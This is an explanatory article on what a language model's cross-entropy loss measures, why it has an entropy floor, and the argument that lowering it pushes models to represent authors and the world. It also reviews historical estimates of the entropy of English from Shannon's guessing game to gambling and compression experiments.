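# Why next-word prediction may push language models to model people and the world, and how entropy limits the loss

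## What does a language model's loss measure?

A language model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes text as input and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models. Their developers train the network on an enormous body of text. At each point, they compare its probabilities with the piece that actually follows, then adjust the network slightly to make that piece more probable. The loss is a number that measures how far the predictions fall short. It cannot drop to zero because even a perfectly informed reader could not foresee every word, and the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text.

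According to a well-known argument, once a language model has learned spelling, grammar and how one sentence leads to the next, its loss can fall further only if it also learns something about the people who write and the world they write about. Whether this is right depends partly on what the loss measures.

### Tokens and probabilities

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are typically characters or parts of words, as Adler and Tang (2026) explain in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and at each position in the text it outputs a probability for each one. These probabilities add up to 1. In a simplified example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the model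 is given the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and the rest to "your" and "that".

The loss at this position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits, and if it is "the", the loss is 1.60 bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits. The loss would be infinite if the model had given the token a probability of zero, but this does not happen in practice because the last step of the network's computation makes every probability greater than zero.

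The loss uses a logarithm so that the losses of the tokens add up to the loss of a whole passage. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Researchers usually report the average loss per token, called the cross-entropy loss. The text itself supplies the correct next token at every step, so nobody has to label the answers. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe the training as self-supervised for this reason.

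### Why the loss has a floor

Suppose that after a given context the next token really does follow some set of probabilities, p, and that the model's probabilities are q. The expected loss is then the average of −log₂ q(y) over the tokens y, weighted by how often each one truly occurs. Adding and subtracting log₂ p(y) inside the sum splits it in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

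The first term on the right is the entropy of p. It does not contain q, so nothing about the model can change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence for short) from the true probabilities to the model's, and it is never negative. The proof needs one fact about the natural logarithm: ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put q(y)/p(y) in place of x, multiply by p(y), and sum over the tokens that can occur:

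$$\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y \bigl(q(y)-p(y)\bigr) \;\le\; 0$$

The last step holds because the p(y) add up to 1 and the q(y) to no more than 1. The left side is minus the KL divergence (in natural-log units), so the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) average both terms over all contexts and split the whole loss the same way, into an irreducible part, the entropy floor, and a reducible part, which is zero only if the model matches the true probabilities.

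For example, suppose only "yes" and "no" can follow some context, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Next token | True probability | Loss if a predictor used the true probabilities | Model's probability | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.9 | 0.152 bits | 0.7 | 0.515 bits |
| no | 0.1 | 3.322 bits | 0.3 | 1.737 bits |
| Average, weighted by true probability | | 0.469 bits | | 0.637 bits |

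The entropy is 0.469 bits, the model's expected loss is 0.637 bits, and the gap of 0.168 bits is the KL divergence. When "no" comes up, the model has a lower loss than the true distribution would, because it gave that token a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1. But "no" comes up only one time in ten, so the model's average loss over many trials is still higher. Overconfidence also raises the loss: a model that gave "yes" 0.99 would have an expected loss of 0.677 bits, higher than that of the model that gave it 0.7. All of these predictors would pick "yes" as the most likely token and be right 90% of the time, so they have the same accuracy even though their losses differ.

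The "true probabilities" are an idealisation. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) proposed treating sources of text, including written English, as random processes that pick each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. These probabilities are unknown, so researchers have to estimate the floor for real text.

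The floor also depends on how much preceding text the predictor can use. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write the floor as a separate conditional entropy for each context length. This entropy falls as the context grows, so a predictor that uses the last hundred tokens has a lower floor than one that uses only the last two. As the context gets longer, the conditional entropy approaches the entropy rate of the source.

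A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that, for every calibrated model, the difference between the loss and the floor is exactly the information about the next token that the context contains and the model doesn't use. Suppose, for the same two tokens as before, that "yes" is 90% likely in half of all contexts and 10% likely in the other half. A model that ignores the context and always gives fifty-fifty is calibrated, because "yes" follows half the time. Its loss is 1 bit per token and the floor is 0.469, so it leaves 0.531 bits of information per token unused.

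Real models seem to be close enough to calibrated for the result to matter. When the same researchers corrected the calibration of 45 publicly available models, the loss fell by less than 0.34%. For their own character-level models, the gain was under 1% of the estimated reducible loss. This suggests that most of the improvement still available to a trained model would come from using information already in the context. The mathematics doesn't specify what kind of information this is, because the loss would measure a missed spelling rule and a misjudged motive in the same unit, bits.

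### Bits, nats, perplexity and characters

Papers report losses in different units, so comparing the raw figures can mislead. As Shannon pointed out, the base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and base e gives natural units, now usually called nats. Machine-learning software mostly uses nats. Dividing a loss in nats by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits. The loss of 0.637 bits in the example above is 0.441 nats.

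Some papers give perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits (or e raised to the power of the loss in nats). A model that spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens has a loss of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8, so perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. In the earlier example, the model's perplexity is about 1.56, and with the true probabilities it would be 1.38.

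Different models split text into tokens differently. A model with a larger vocabulary makes fewer predictions for the same page, but each is harder because there are more candidates. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) note in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that in theory these two effects should cancel over the whole text. The loss per token will still differ, so it is a poor way to compare models that use different tokens. Dividing a passage's total loss in bits by its number of characters gives a more comparable figure. For illustration, a loss of 2 nats per token, with tokens averaging four characters, is 2.89 bits per token, or 0.72 bits per character. Dividing by bytes works the same way, and in plain English text a character is nearly always one byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use nats per byte to put models that predict single characters on the same chart as ordinary ones.

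### Prediction as compression

A language model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is almost exactly the size of the file you get by using the model to compress that text without losing anything. The method is called arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the token that occurs, divides that part again for the next token, and so on. In an example from Delétang and colleagues, the letter A has probability 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The letter I then has probability 0.6, which narrows the interval to 0.09 to 0.36. The final interval's width is the product of all the probabilities, and specifying a number in an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits, which is the sum of the losses on each token. The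 receiver recovers the text by running the same model and checking which part of the interval contains the number at each step. A better predictor leaves a wider final interval, so the file needs fewer digits.

Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. Chinchilla shrank the text to 8.3% of its size, or about 0.66 bits per byte, while the common compression program gzip shrank it to 32.3%. Some of Chinchilla's advantage may come from memory, because its training text included Wikipedia. The 8.3% also leaves out the model itself, which the receiver needs to decompress the text. With the parameters counted, the compressed file is about 140 times the size of the original. This makes the method impractical for sending one file, but the 8.3% is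 still a valid measure of how well the model predicts the text.

Conversely, any compressor can be used to predict the next symbol in a text, by appending each candidate and checking which one lengthens the compressed file least. In this sense even gzip is a language model, though a weak one. Its compressed file is 32.3% of the original size, which it achieves with little more than a record of repeated strings.

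### Pretraining and what comes after it

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first stage of making a language model and the only one whose goal is simply to predict ordinary text. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In the stage they call alignment, developers then adjust the model towards the answers that people want. For current systems, this later training includes a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

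After pretraining, the model's probability for a token estimates how often that token would follow in text of the kind it was trained on. Reinforcement learning then makes the model give more probability to outputs that scored well, so we can no longer expect its probabilities to match the frequencies of ordinary writing. The loss still equals entropy plus KL divergence, but training no longer aims to reduce the KL divergence. An argument from the loss therefore applies most directly to the pretrained model, and applies to the finished product only to the extent that it keeps what the model learned in pretraining.

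### World models, probes and interventions

People often summarize the argument's conclusion by saying that language models acquire a "world model". Quanta Magazine likens a world model to a "computational snow globe", a miniature of reality inside a system that the system can use to test predictions and decisions. But people use the term "world model" for at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

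A short story from Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis, which Andreas uses in the talk *Language Models as World Models*, helps to separate them. Janet and Penny are at the store to buy presents for Jack. Janet wants to buy him a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. A system might hold the fact that a top is a toy, which is true whatever happens in the story. To follow the story, it would also have to track the current state: Jack owns a top, and Janet has not yet bought anything. To predict what happens if Janet goes ahead, it would need rules for how the situation changes, such as that Jack will have two tops if Janet buys one and gives it to him, and that people often return duplicate presents. A model could hold many facts and still lose track of who owns what, or it could track the state as far as the text describes it without having any general rule for working out what an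 action would lead to.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives an experimentally testable definition of a world model that covers only states. Under this definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function can turn its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) into a simplified description of whatever produced the data. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the robot's position on a floor plan, which greatly simplifies a real living room. The definition excludes two trivial cases. In the first, an equally simple function can read the same description directly from the input, so the network has contributed nothing. In the second, the description is already part of the output that the task requires.

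Researchers call this simple function a probe. They run many texts through a network, record its activations, and train a small classifier to recover some fact about each text from the activations, such as whether a review is favourable. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

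Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing its activations while it runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. Li and colleagues describe how, in 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value tracked the reviewer's sentiment remarkably well. When they held this unit at one value, the network produced positive text, and when they held it at another, it produced negative text. A later paper questioned how much the unit matters for prediction, and the unit does not determine the next character on its own. Still, a network trained only to predict the next character had learned to represent the reviewer's sentiment.

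## Why would better prediction require knowledge of people and the world?

Happy and angry customers choose different words, and Radford's network learned to tell them apart because doing so improved its predictions. The general argument is that nearly everything people know about one another and the world can improve prediction in the same way.

Gwern Branwen's essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), gives the fullest version of the argument, which he calls "the pretraining thesis". He follows a single model through training and gives a rough loss in bits per character at each stage. He says the numbers are only for illustration. They come from his experience of watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time, whereas GPT-3 predicts tokens.

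### From letters to motives

A model that treats all 256 possible bytes as equally likely has a loss of 8 bits per character. It first learns that "e" is common, that "z" is rare and that a space appears about every five characters. This lowers the loss to about 5 bits, though its output is still gibberish. Next it learns which words exist, along with plurals and punctuation. It can now often complete a word from its first half. The loss drops to 3 or 4 bits, and the model writes correctly spelled words that make no sense together.

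By this point the model can gain little more from patterns within words, so it next reduces the loss by learning connections between them. Nautical terms turn up together in sea stories. If "Jefferson" has just appeared, "Washington" may follow soon, so the model puts some probability on a "W", and if the "W" comes, it gives "ashington" a probability of nearly 1. Associations like these bring the loss below 3 bits. Then words such as "after" begin to help, because "Jefferson was President after" narrows down what can follow. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense. Models that only count short sequences of words begin to fall behind here, since they can't reliably do things like close a bracket opened much earlier.

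The reductions in loss now get much smaller. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model with no knowledge of names and gender gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, so its loss at the pronoun is 1 bit. A model that has learned that Janelle is a woman's name has almost no loss there. The sentence has 73 characters, so this knowledge reduces the loss by 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character (Branwen says "barely <0.02"). Any reader would notice "he" at once, but it hardly affects the average loss. Most sentences don't contain such a choice. If one came up every thousand characters, the reduction over the whole text would be 0.001 bits per character.

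At a loss between 1 and 2 bits, the model's writing can pass for a person's for a few sentences. Then it makes errors: a character who was alive is dead ten sentences later, someone does something physically implausible, or an argument makes no progress. Branwen estimates that each of these errors adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He puts human predictors at about 0.7 bits per character and attributes the remaining gap of more than 0.4 to everything the model still gets wrong, including causes and motives. A model may lose track of a dinner where a dozen guests are scheming against one another, or expect ice cream in a freezer to melt. If it gives "freeze" a probability of 0.1 where a sensible reader would give it 0.9, it loses about 3.2 bits more than the reader does on that word. Branwen infers that the last few bits are the most valuable because eliminating them requires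 the most intelligence.

The figure of 0.7 is too imprecise to use as an endpoint. Chinchilla already scores below it, at 0.66 bits per byte on Wikipedia, but that is different text, and the model had probably seen some of it in training. The argument depends only on models learning the easily learned regularities first and knowledge of people and the world later, with ever smaller reductions in loss.

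### Mahoney, Collobert and Sutskever

The idea is older than large language models. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed compression as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney pointed out that completing "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?"

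He gave a fuller version of the reasoning in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. Suppose a machine can compute the true probability P of any string of text, including any dialogue. When the judge asks a question q, the machine can work out the probability of each possible answer a:

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

Here qa is the question followed by the answer. If the machine picks its answers with these probabilities, it gives each one exactly as often as people would, so the judge can't tell it from a person by its answers. Perfect prediction would therefore be enough to pass the test.

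A loss near the human range evidently doesn't guarantee human-like knowledge, at least when the range is as wide as Shannon's. He put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney mentioned a statistical model from 1996 with a loss of 1.22, which is within that range. Mahoney thought it unclear whether the problem of matching human prediction had been solved, because the human benchmark was so uncertain. Yet in 2009 he still wrote that no machine could pass the Turing test.

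Mahoney also tested whether better compressors use more than spelling. He ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*, then scrambled the books by swapping letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. Scrambling made the text harder to compress, especially for the better programs. Mahoney concluded that these programs made greater use of grammar and meaning. This is plausible for grammar, but the evidence on meaning is weaker, because swapping phrases also creates unfamiliar sequences of words where the phrases meet. Those sequences would be harder to predict even for a program that had only learned which strings tend to follow which.

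*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert et al., 2011) compares how well programs and people predict English text. One of the best programs that predicted text from short runs of preceding characters had reached 1.46 bits per character, while people betting on the next character in an experiment by Cover and King had reached about 1.25. These people drew on everything they knew about the language and the world, so Collobert and colleagues ask whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2-bit difference. The paper describes 1.25 as a lower bound on the entropy of English, but the bets give an upper bound, because a predictor's expected loss can't be below the entropy. The room for improvement could therefore be larger than 0.2 bits.

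Branwen quotes this question with approval but stops just before the sceptical reply. Collobert and colleagues doubted that the loss was a good training objective, because the most common phrases largely determine its value, while a rare but correct phrase teaches as much about grammar as a common one. They also feared that, with networks large enough for the task, measuring the loss precisely enough might take an impractical amount of training text. So they instead trained their networks to score an 11-word window of real text higher than the same window with a different word in the middle.

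After seven weeks of training, first on Wikipedia and then on Wikipedia and Reuters together, the networks improved results on several language tasks, such as working out who did what to whom in a sentence. In an earlier version, trained on Wikipedia alone, the words closest to "France" in the network's representation were "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany". The network had learned something about what words mean by learning which ones fit in a text. Its designers had deliberately avoided the next-word loss, but later language models went back to it with far more data and computing power.

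Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example of this argument in March 2023. In a recorded conversation, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023), he described text as "a projection of the world". In his view, a network that predicts text well must learn about whatever produced it, including people's hopes, dreams and motivations. He then asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the next word to predict is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that a reader has to understand the story better to predict that word better.

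Suppose a detective novel has ten suspects, and the next word is the culprit's name. A model that has only kept track of the characters gives each suspect a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 3.3 bits. A model that has worked out the solution and gives the culprit 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits. The difference is large for one word, but if the novel is 500,000 characters long, solving the crime lowers the average loss by only about 0.000006 bits per character. A model could also beat one in ten more easily, by learning that the culprit in detective stories is rarely the first person the police arrest. This is real knowledge, but it is about how novelists write, and the model could use it without understanding any of the clues.

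### Inferring the author

Sutskever's example has two kinds of people in it, the suspects and the novelist. Knowledge of either can help a predictor, but the author matters in every text, including those with no characters at all. What people write depends on what they know, want and believe. A predictor usually isn't told any of this and has to infer it from the words so far. If a stands for a possible kind of author, the best prediction is a weighted average:

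$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{next} \mid a, \text{context})$$

The first factor is the probability that this kind of author wrote the context, and the second is the probability that such an author would continue with this token.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. A single author writes each article by listing propositions he or she believes. Each article by an A-type or B-type author is consistent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

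A made-up example shows how much knowing the author's type can help. Suppose the two sets have eight propositions each, with none in common, the three types of author are equally common, and authors pick at random from the propositions they believe. A model that ignores authorship can do no better than give all 16 propositions equal probability, for a loss of 4 bits per proposition. If it knows the author is A-type, only eight are possible and the loss is 3 bits. The model can infer the type from the text. If the first proposition comes from the A set, the author can't be B-type, and is twice as likely to be A-type as O-type, because an O-type author chooses from all 16. Each further proposition from the A set doubles the odds of A-type over O-type, so after five in a row they are 32 to 1. Averaged over all three types, knowing the type saves two-thirds of a bit per proposition.

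Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, and used them to train a small recurrent network (an older design that reads a text in order and keeps a running memory). The articles had no author labels. But a simple probe could identify the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on articles the probe hadn't seen. Andreas then set the network's starting memory to its average state for A-type articles. The network produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. So the network had inferred the author's type from the text, and that inference affected what it wrote.

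The result is clean partly because the world is so simple. Beliefs here are just lists of sentences, so a network that has learned which sentences occur together has learned everything there is to learn about the authors. Andreas grants that real people's beliefs are too complicated for such a list, and that people write to achieve something. In his account of ordinary text, a person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. These lead to an intention to communicate something, which in turn leads to the words, the only part of this process that a language model receives.

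Knowledge of people and knowledge of the world can favor different predictions. Andreas imagines a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it well, a model has to predict what else a person with this belief would say, although the belief is presumably false and few people hold it. A model that predicted only true statements about rutabagas would have a higher loss on this text.

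Stephanie Lin and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked language models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones with an ordinary prompt. The share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed any answers. The models seem to have had some correct information that they used only when the text suggested an author who cared about being right, though about 42% of their answers were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt.

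Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial and approximate representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what the models write. He doesn't claim that a model as a whole has beliefs or intentions of its own, and he says the evidence covers narrow slices of what people have in their heads. Branwen goes further, arguing in an appendix to his essay that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent is an agent. The argument about prediction requires only that a model can predict people better by representing what they know and want.

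### Five premises

Put together, these versions make an argument with five premises:

1. What comes next in a text depends partly on the people who write it and on the world they write about.
2. A model that knows about these people and this world can therefore reach a lower loss than one that doesn't.
3. Cheaper regularities, such as spelling, grammar and common phrases, run out while the loss is still above the floor.
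4. With larger models, more text and more computing power, training keeps lowering the loss towards the floor.
5. Training does this by finding the knowledge itself and not some substitute that predicts the same text equally well.

If all five hold, a language model whose loss gets close enough to the floor has learned about people and the world. The first two are hard to dispute. A model that can't use what the context reveals about an author or a situation will have a higher loss than one that can.

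Simple patterns run out sooner in some texts than in others. In a later essay, *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Branwen discusses a contest to compress the same billion bytes of Wikipedia on which Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla. He thinks predicting a fixed copy of an encyclopedia mostly tests how well a model has learned local patterns in the wording. He would prefer a contest to predict how Wikipedia's articles will change over the next month or year, because a model would then need some idea of which facts will go out of date. If he is right, two models could differ substantially in what they know about the world and still get similar scores on the fixed copy.

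### Branwen's doubts

The last two premises concern what training achieves in practice, and Branwen had long doubted them. He calls the thesis "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him and felt too much like a magic trick. Other methods solve artificial intelligence in theory. One is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every program that could be generating its observations. Even the practical variants of such methods can need computers bigger than the universe, and next-word prediction might have turned out to be just as useless in practice.

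Branwen lists several reasons the loss might stop falling too early. Logic and causation might leave such faint traces in text that a model would need more text than exists. Models might have to be absurdly large to get past the surface of language. Or the networks of the day might have the wrong design and level off at a high loss no matter what anyone did. The worry about data was reasonable. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, an early progress report on his doctorate, Mahoney had extrapolated that solving the problem would take about 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text. By 2023 Sutskever was talking about what models could learn from trillions of words, hundreds of times more than Mahoney's upper figure.

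The loss might also keep falling because a model uses all its capacity for better surface patterns and more memorised facts, without ever learning to reason. This possibility casts doubt on premise 5, and a falling loss doesn't rule it out, because the loss would fall either way.

GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. It was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and its loss roughly matched the trend from smaller models. This is direct evidence for premise 4, though only over the range of sizes that OpenAI had tried. GPT-3 could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. This ability is indirect evidence for premise 5, and Branwen took it as a sign that GPT-3 had learned something more general than surface patterns. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

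He also gives a reason to expect networks to learn knowledge rather than substitutes for it. He calls neural networks "lazy", meaning that they learn whatever is easiest first. For addition, that is memorising sums, and a network can probably store tens of thousands of them in the space a general procedure would need. But there are 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers. As the training text includes more sums, a memorised table has to keep growing while the procedure stays the same size, so the procedure eventually becomes the simpler way to predict the text.

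Addition is a favourable case for this reasoning because it has an exact rule and unlimited examples. Branwen says that a learner can master very common problems one by one, without seeing what they share, and that it may be unable to do better than memorise very rare ones. A general understanding helps only with problems in between, which are similar to others but not too similar. Much of what people know about motives may lie in that middle range, since betrayals and apologies appear in many books and no two are quite alike. But nobody can write down the rule for a betrayal as they can for addition, so it is harder to say what the network should learn, or to check whether it has learned it.

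Branwen has not fully resolved this doubt. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he says the biggest anomaly in the field is that neural networks are "smart in such stupid ways". He proposes a different way of training very large networks to achieve what he calls true generalisation, but rates the proposal "unlikely".

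## How unpredictable is English, and does it have a fixed entropy?

The argument's third and fourth premises refer to a floor, but nobody can calculate it directly, because the true probabilities of English are unknown. Counting symbols in text can only approximate it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all of them were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Counting how often each symbol occurs lowers this to 4.03 bits, counting pairs lowers it to 3.32, and counting triples lowers it to about 3.1. Longer sequences soon become too numerous to count, since there are more than 200 trillion possible sequences of ten symbols.

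Shannon therefore used a person to measure how predictable English is. Anyone fluent in English knows a lot about which letters tend to follow which, even if they couldn't write that knowledge down as a table of probabilities.

### The guessing game

The subject sees the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next symbol. She keeps guessing until she is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one passage, which begins "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the subject needed 15 guesses for the "r" of "reverse" and 17 for the "v". She then got the next three letters on the first try and the last one on the second. In "motorcycle", only the "m" and the first "c" took more than one guess. She guessed 79 of the passage's 102 symbols on the first try.

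For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject could consult a dictionary, a list of common words and tables of letter frequencies. Her first guess at the next letter was right 60 times out of 100 when she knew the previous 14 letters, and 80 times out of 100 in a further test where she knew the previous 100. The paper doesn't name her, but Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998), in *Entropy of English text*, say she was Shannon's wife.

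### From guesses to bits

The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage itself. An exact copy of the subject, given only the numbers, could recover the text by making the same guesses in the same order and keeping the first guess where the number is 1, the fifth where it is 5, and so on. So for someone who knows the preceding text, the next number is exactly as uncertain as the next letter. Ignoring that text and using only how often each number comes up can't reduce the uncertainty, so the entropy calculated from those frequencies is an upper bound on the entropy of the letters.

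A lower bound is harder to get, because texts with different entropies can produce the same guess numbers. Take an alphabet of two symbols and a subject whose first guess is right 75% of the time. Perhaps one symbol has a 75% chance at every position, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Or perhaps half the positions are certain and the other half are coin tosses. The first guess is still right 75% of the time, but the entropy is only 0.5 bits. These are the two extremes, and Shannon's bounds extend them to 27 symbols. If q₁ is the share of letters that the subject gets on the first guess, q₂ the share on the second, and so on, the entropy F of the next letter satisfies

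$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

with q₂₈ equal to zero.

To prove the lower bound, we first consider a single context, where the possible next letters have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, from most to least likely. We can split this distribution into flat layers. The first covers only the top letter, the second covers the top two equally, and so on. In the two-symbol example, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 split into a layer of 0.5 on the first symbol and a layer of 0.5 shared equally between both. In general, the layer covering i letters has total probability i(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) and entropy log₂ i, because its letters are equally likely. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts, so the entropy in this context is at least the sum of i(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) log₂ i over all layers. An ideal guesser names letters in order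 of probability, so averaging over all contexts turns each pᵢ into qᵢ and gives the left side of the formula.

Mahoney lists the counts for the test with 100 known letters, which are enough to calculate both bounds. The lower bound is easiest to calculate by grouping its terms by guess. A letter found on guess i then contributes i log₂ i − (i − 1) log₂(i − 1) bits, which is 0 for the first guess, 2 for the second and 3.6 for the fifth.

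| Guess on which the subject was right | Share of letters | Adds to upper bound | Adds to lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.258 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.07 | 0.269 | 0.140 |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.152 | 0.097 |
| 5th | 0.04 | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| 6th | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.078 |
| 7th, 9th, 12th and 14th | 0.01 each | 0.266 | 0.188 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.00 | 1.242 bits | 0.648 bits |

The 20 letters that she missed on the first guess account for most of the upper bound and all of the lower one. With so few cases, chance could have changed both bounds a lot. Her third guess was never right and her fourth was right three times, whereas an ideal guesser's third guess would be right at least as often as the fourth in the long run. Shannon smoothed his counts and reported bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Mahoney smoothed them differently and got 0.68 and 1.43. The results for shorter contexts are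 noisy too. The upper bound is 1.7 bits with 13 letters known and 2.1 with 14, although knowing an extra letter can't make English less predictable.

Apart from sampling error, the upper bound holds however badly the subject guesses, but Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser. A poor guesser needs more guesses, which raises both bounds, so the lower one could end up above the true entropy. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that this hadn't happened. Both bounds also apply only to a reader who sees just the previous 100 letters. Shannon thought that paragraphs and chapters might make English more predictable, so even a correct lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter would not apply to a predictor that reads further back.

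### Later estimates

The guess numbers show which letter the subject thought most likely but not how sure she was, and this is why the bounds are so far apart. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had their subjects bet on the next symbol. A winning bet returns 27 times the stake, so someone who has put half her money on the right letter ends up with 13.5 times as much as before. If she starts with one dollar and has Sₙ dollars after n letters, the estimate of the entropy is

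$$\hat H = \log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

For that single bet, this is 4.755 − 3.755, or 1 bit, the same as a language model's loss when it gives the right token a probability of one half. In the long run, a player who knew the true probabilities and bet in proportion to them would get the true entropy, and any other player would get an upper bound on it. At 1.3 bits per character, one dollar would grow to about 10⁷⁸ dollars over 75 characters.

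*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that twelve people bet on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography and individually scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character. Combining their bets gave about 1.25, the figure Collobert and colleagues used. In a second experiment, two people bet on 220 characters from a psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. Mahoney suspects that betting overstates the entropy, because people tend to give unlikely events too much probability.

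These experiments used very little text because people make predictions slowly. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues used a program that predicted each word from the two before it, with small extra models for unknown spellings, capital letters and spacing. They trained it on 583 million words and tested it on the Brown Corpus, a collection of about 6 million characters of varied prose first printed in 1961. The loss was 1.75 bits per character, of which 1.61 came from predicting the words.

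The training text did not include the test text, so this is a valid upper bound, and it depends much less on chance than a bound from 100 guesses does. But it covers 95 printable characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as Shannon's figures. Brown and colleagues called their program's basic idea "almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view, and they expected people to do better.

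Mahoney tried to find out where the entropy lies between Shannon's two bounds by having a compression program play the guessing game, with its letters ranked by probability. A program's loss, unlike a person's, can be measured exactly, so he could see where the loss fell between the bounds calculated from the program's guesses. On the first 10,000 characters of *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the loss was 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. Over the whole book, as the program learned, it was 62%. On *Alice in Wonderland*, the figure also fell with longer contexts, from 86% with one letter to 66% with five. A better predictor is nearly certain in the middle of many words and still unsure at the start of others, which makes it more like the mixture of certainties and coin tosses in the two-symbol example.

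Mahoney then assumed that the figure for English itself would be below 60% and concluded that its entropy was less than 1.0 or 1.1 bits, depending on the smoothing. This inference relies on a trend that had stalled between four and five letters. The program also had no information about words.

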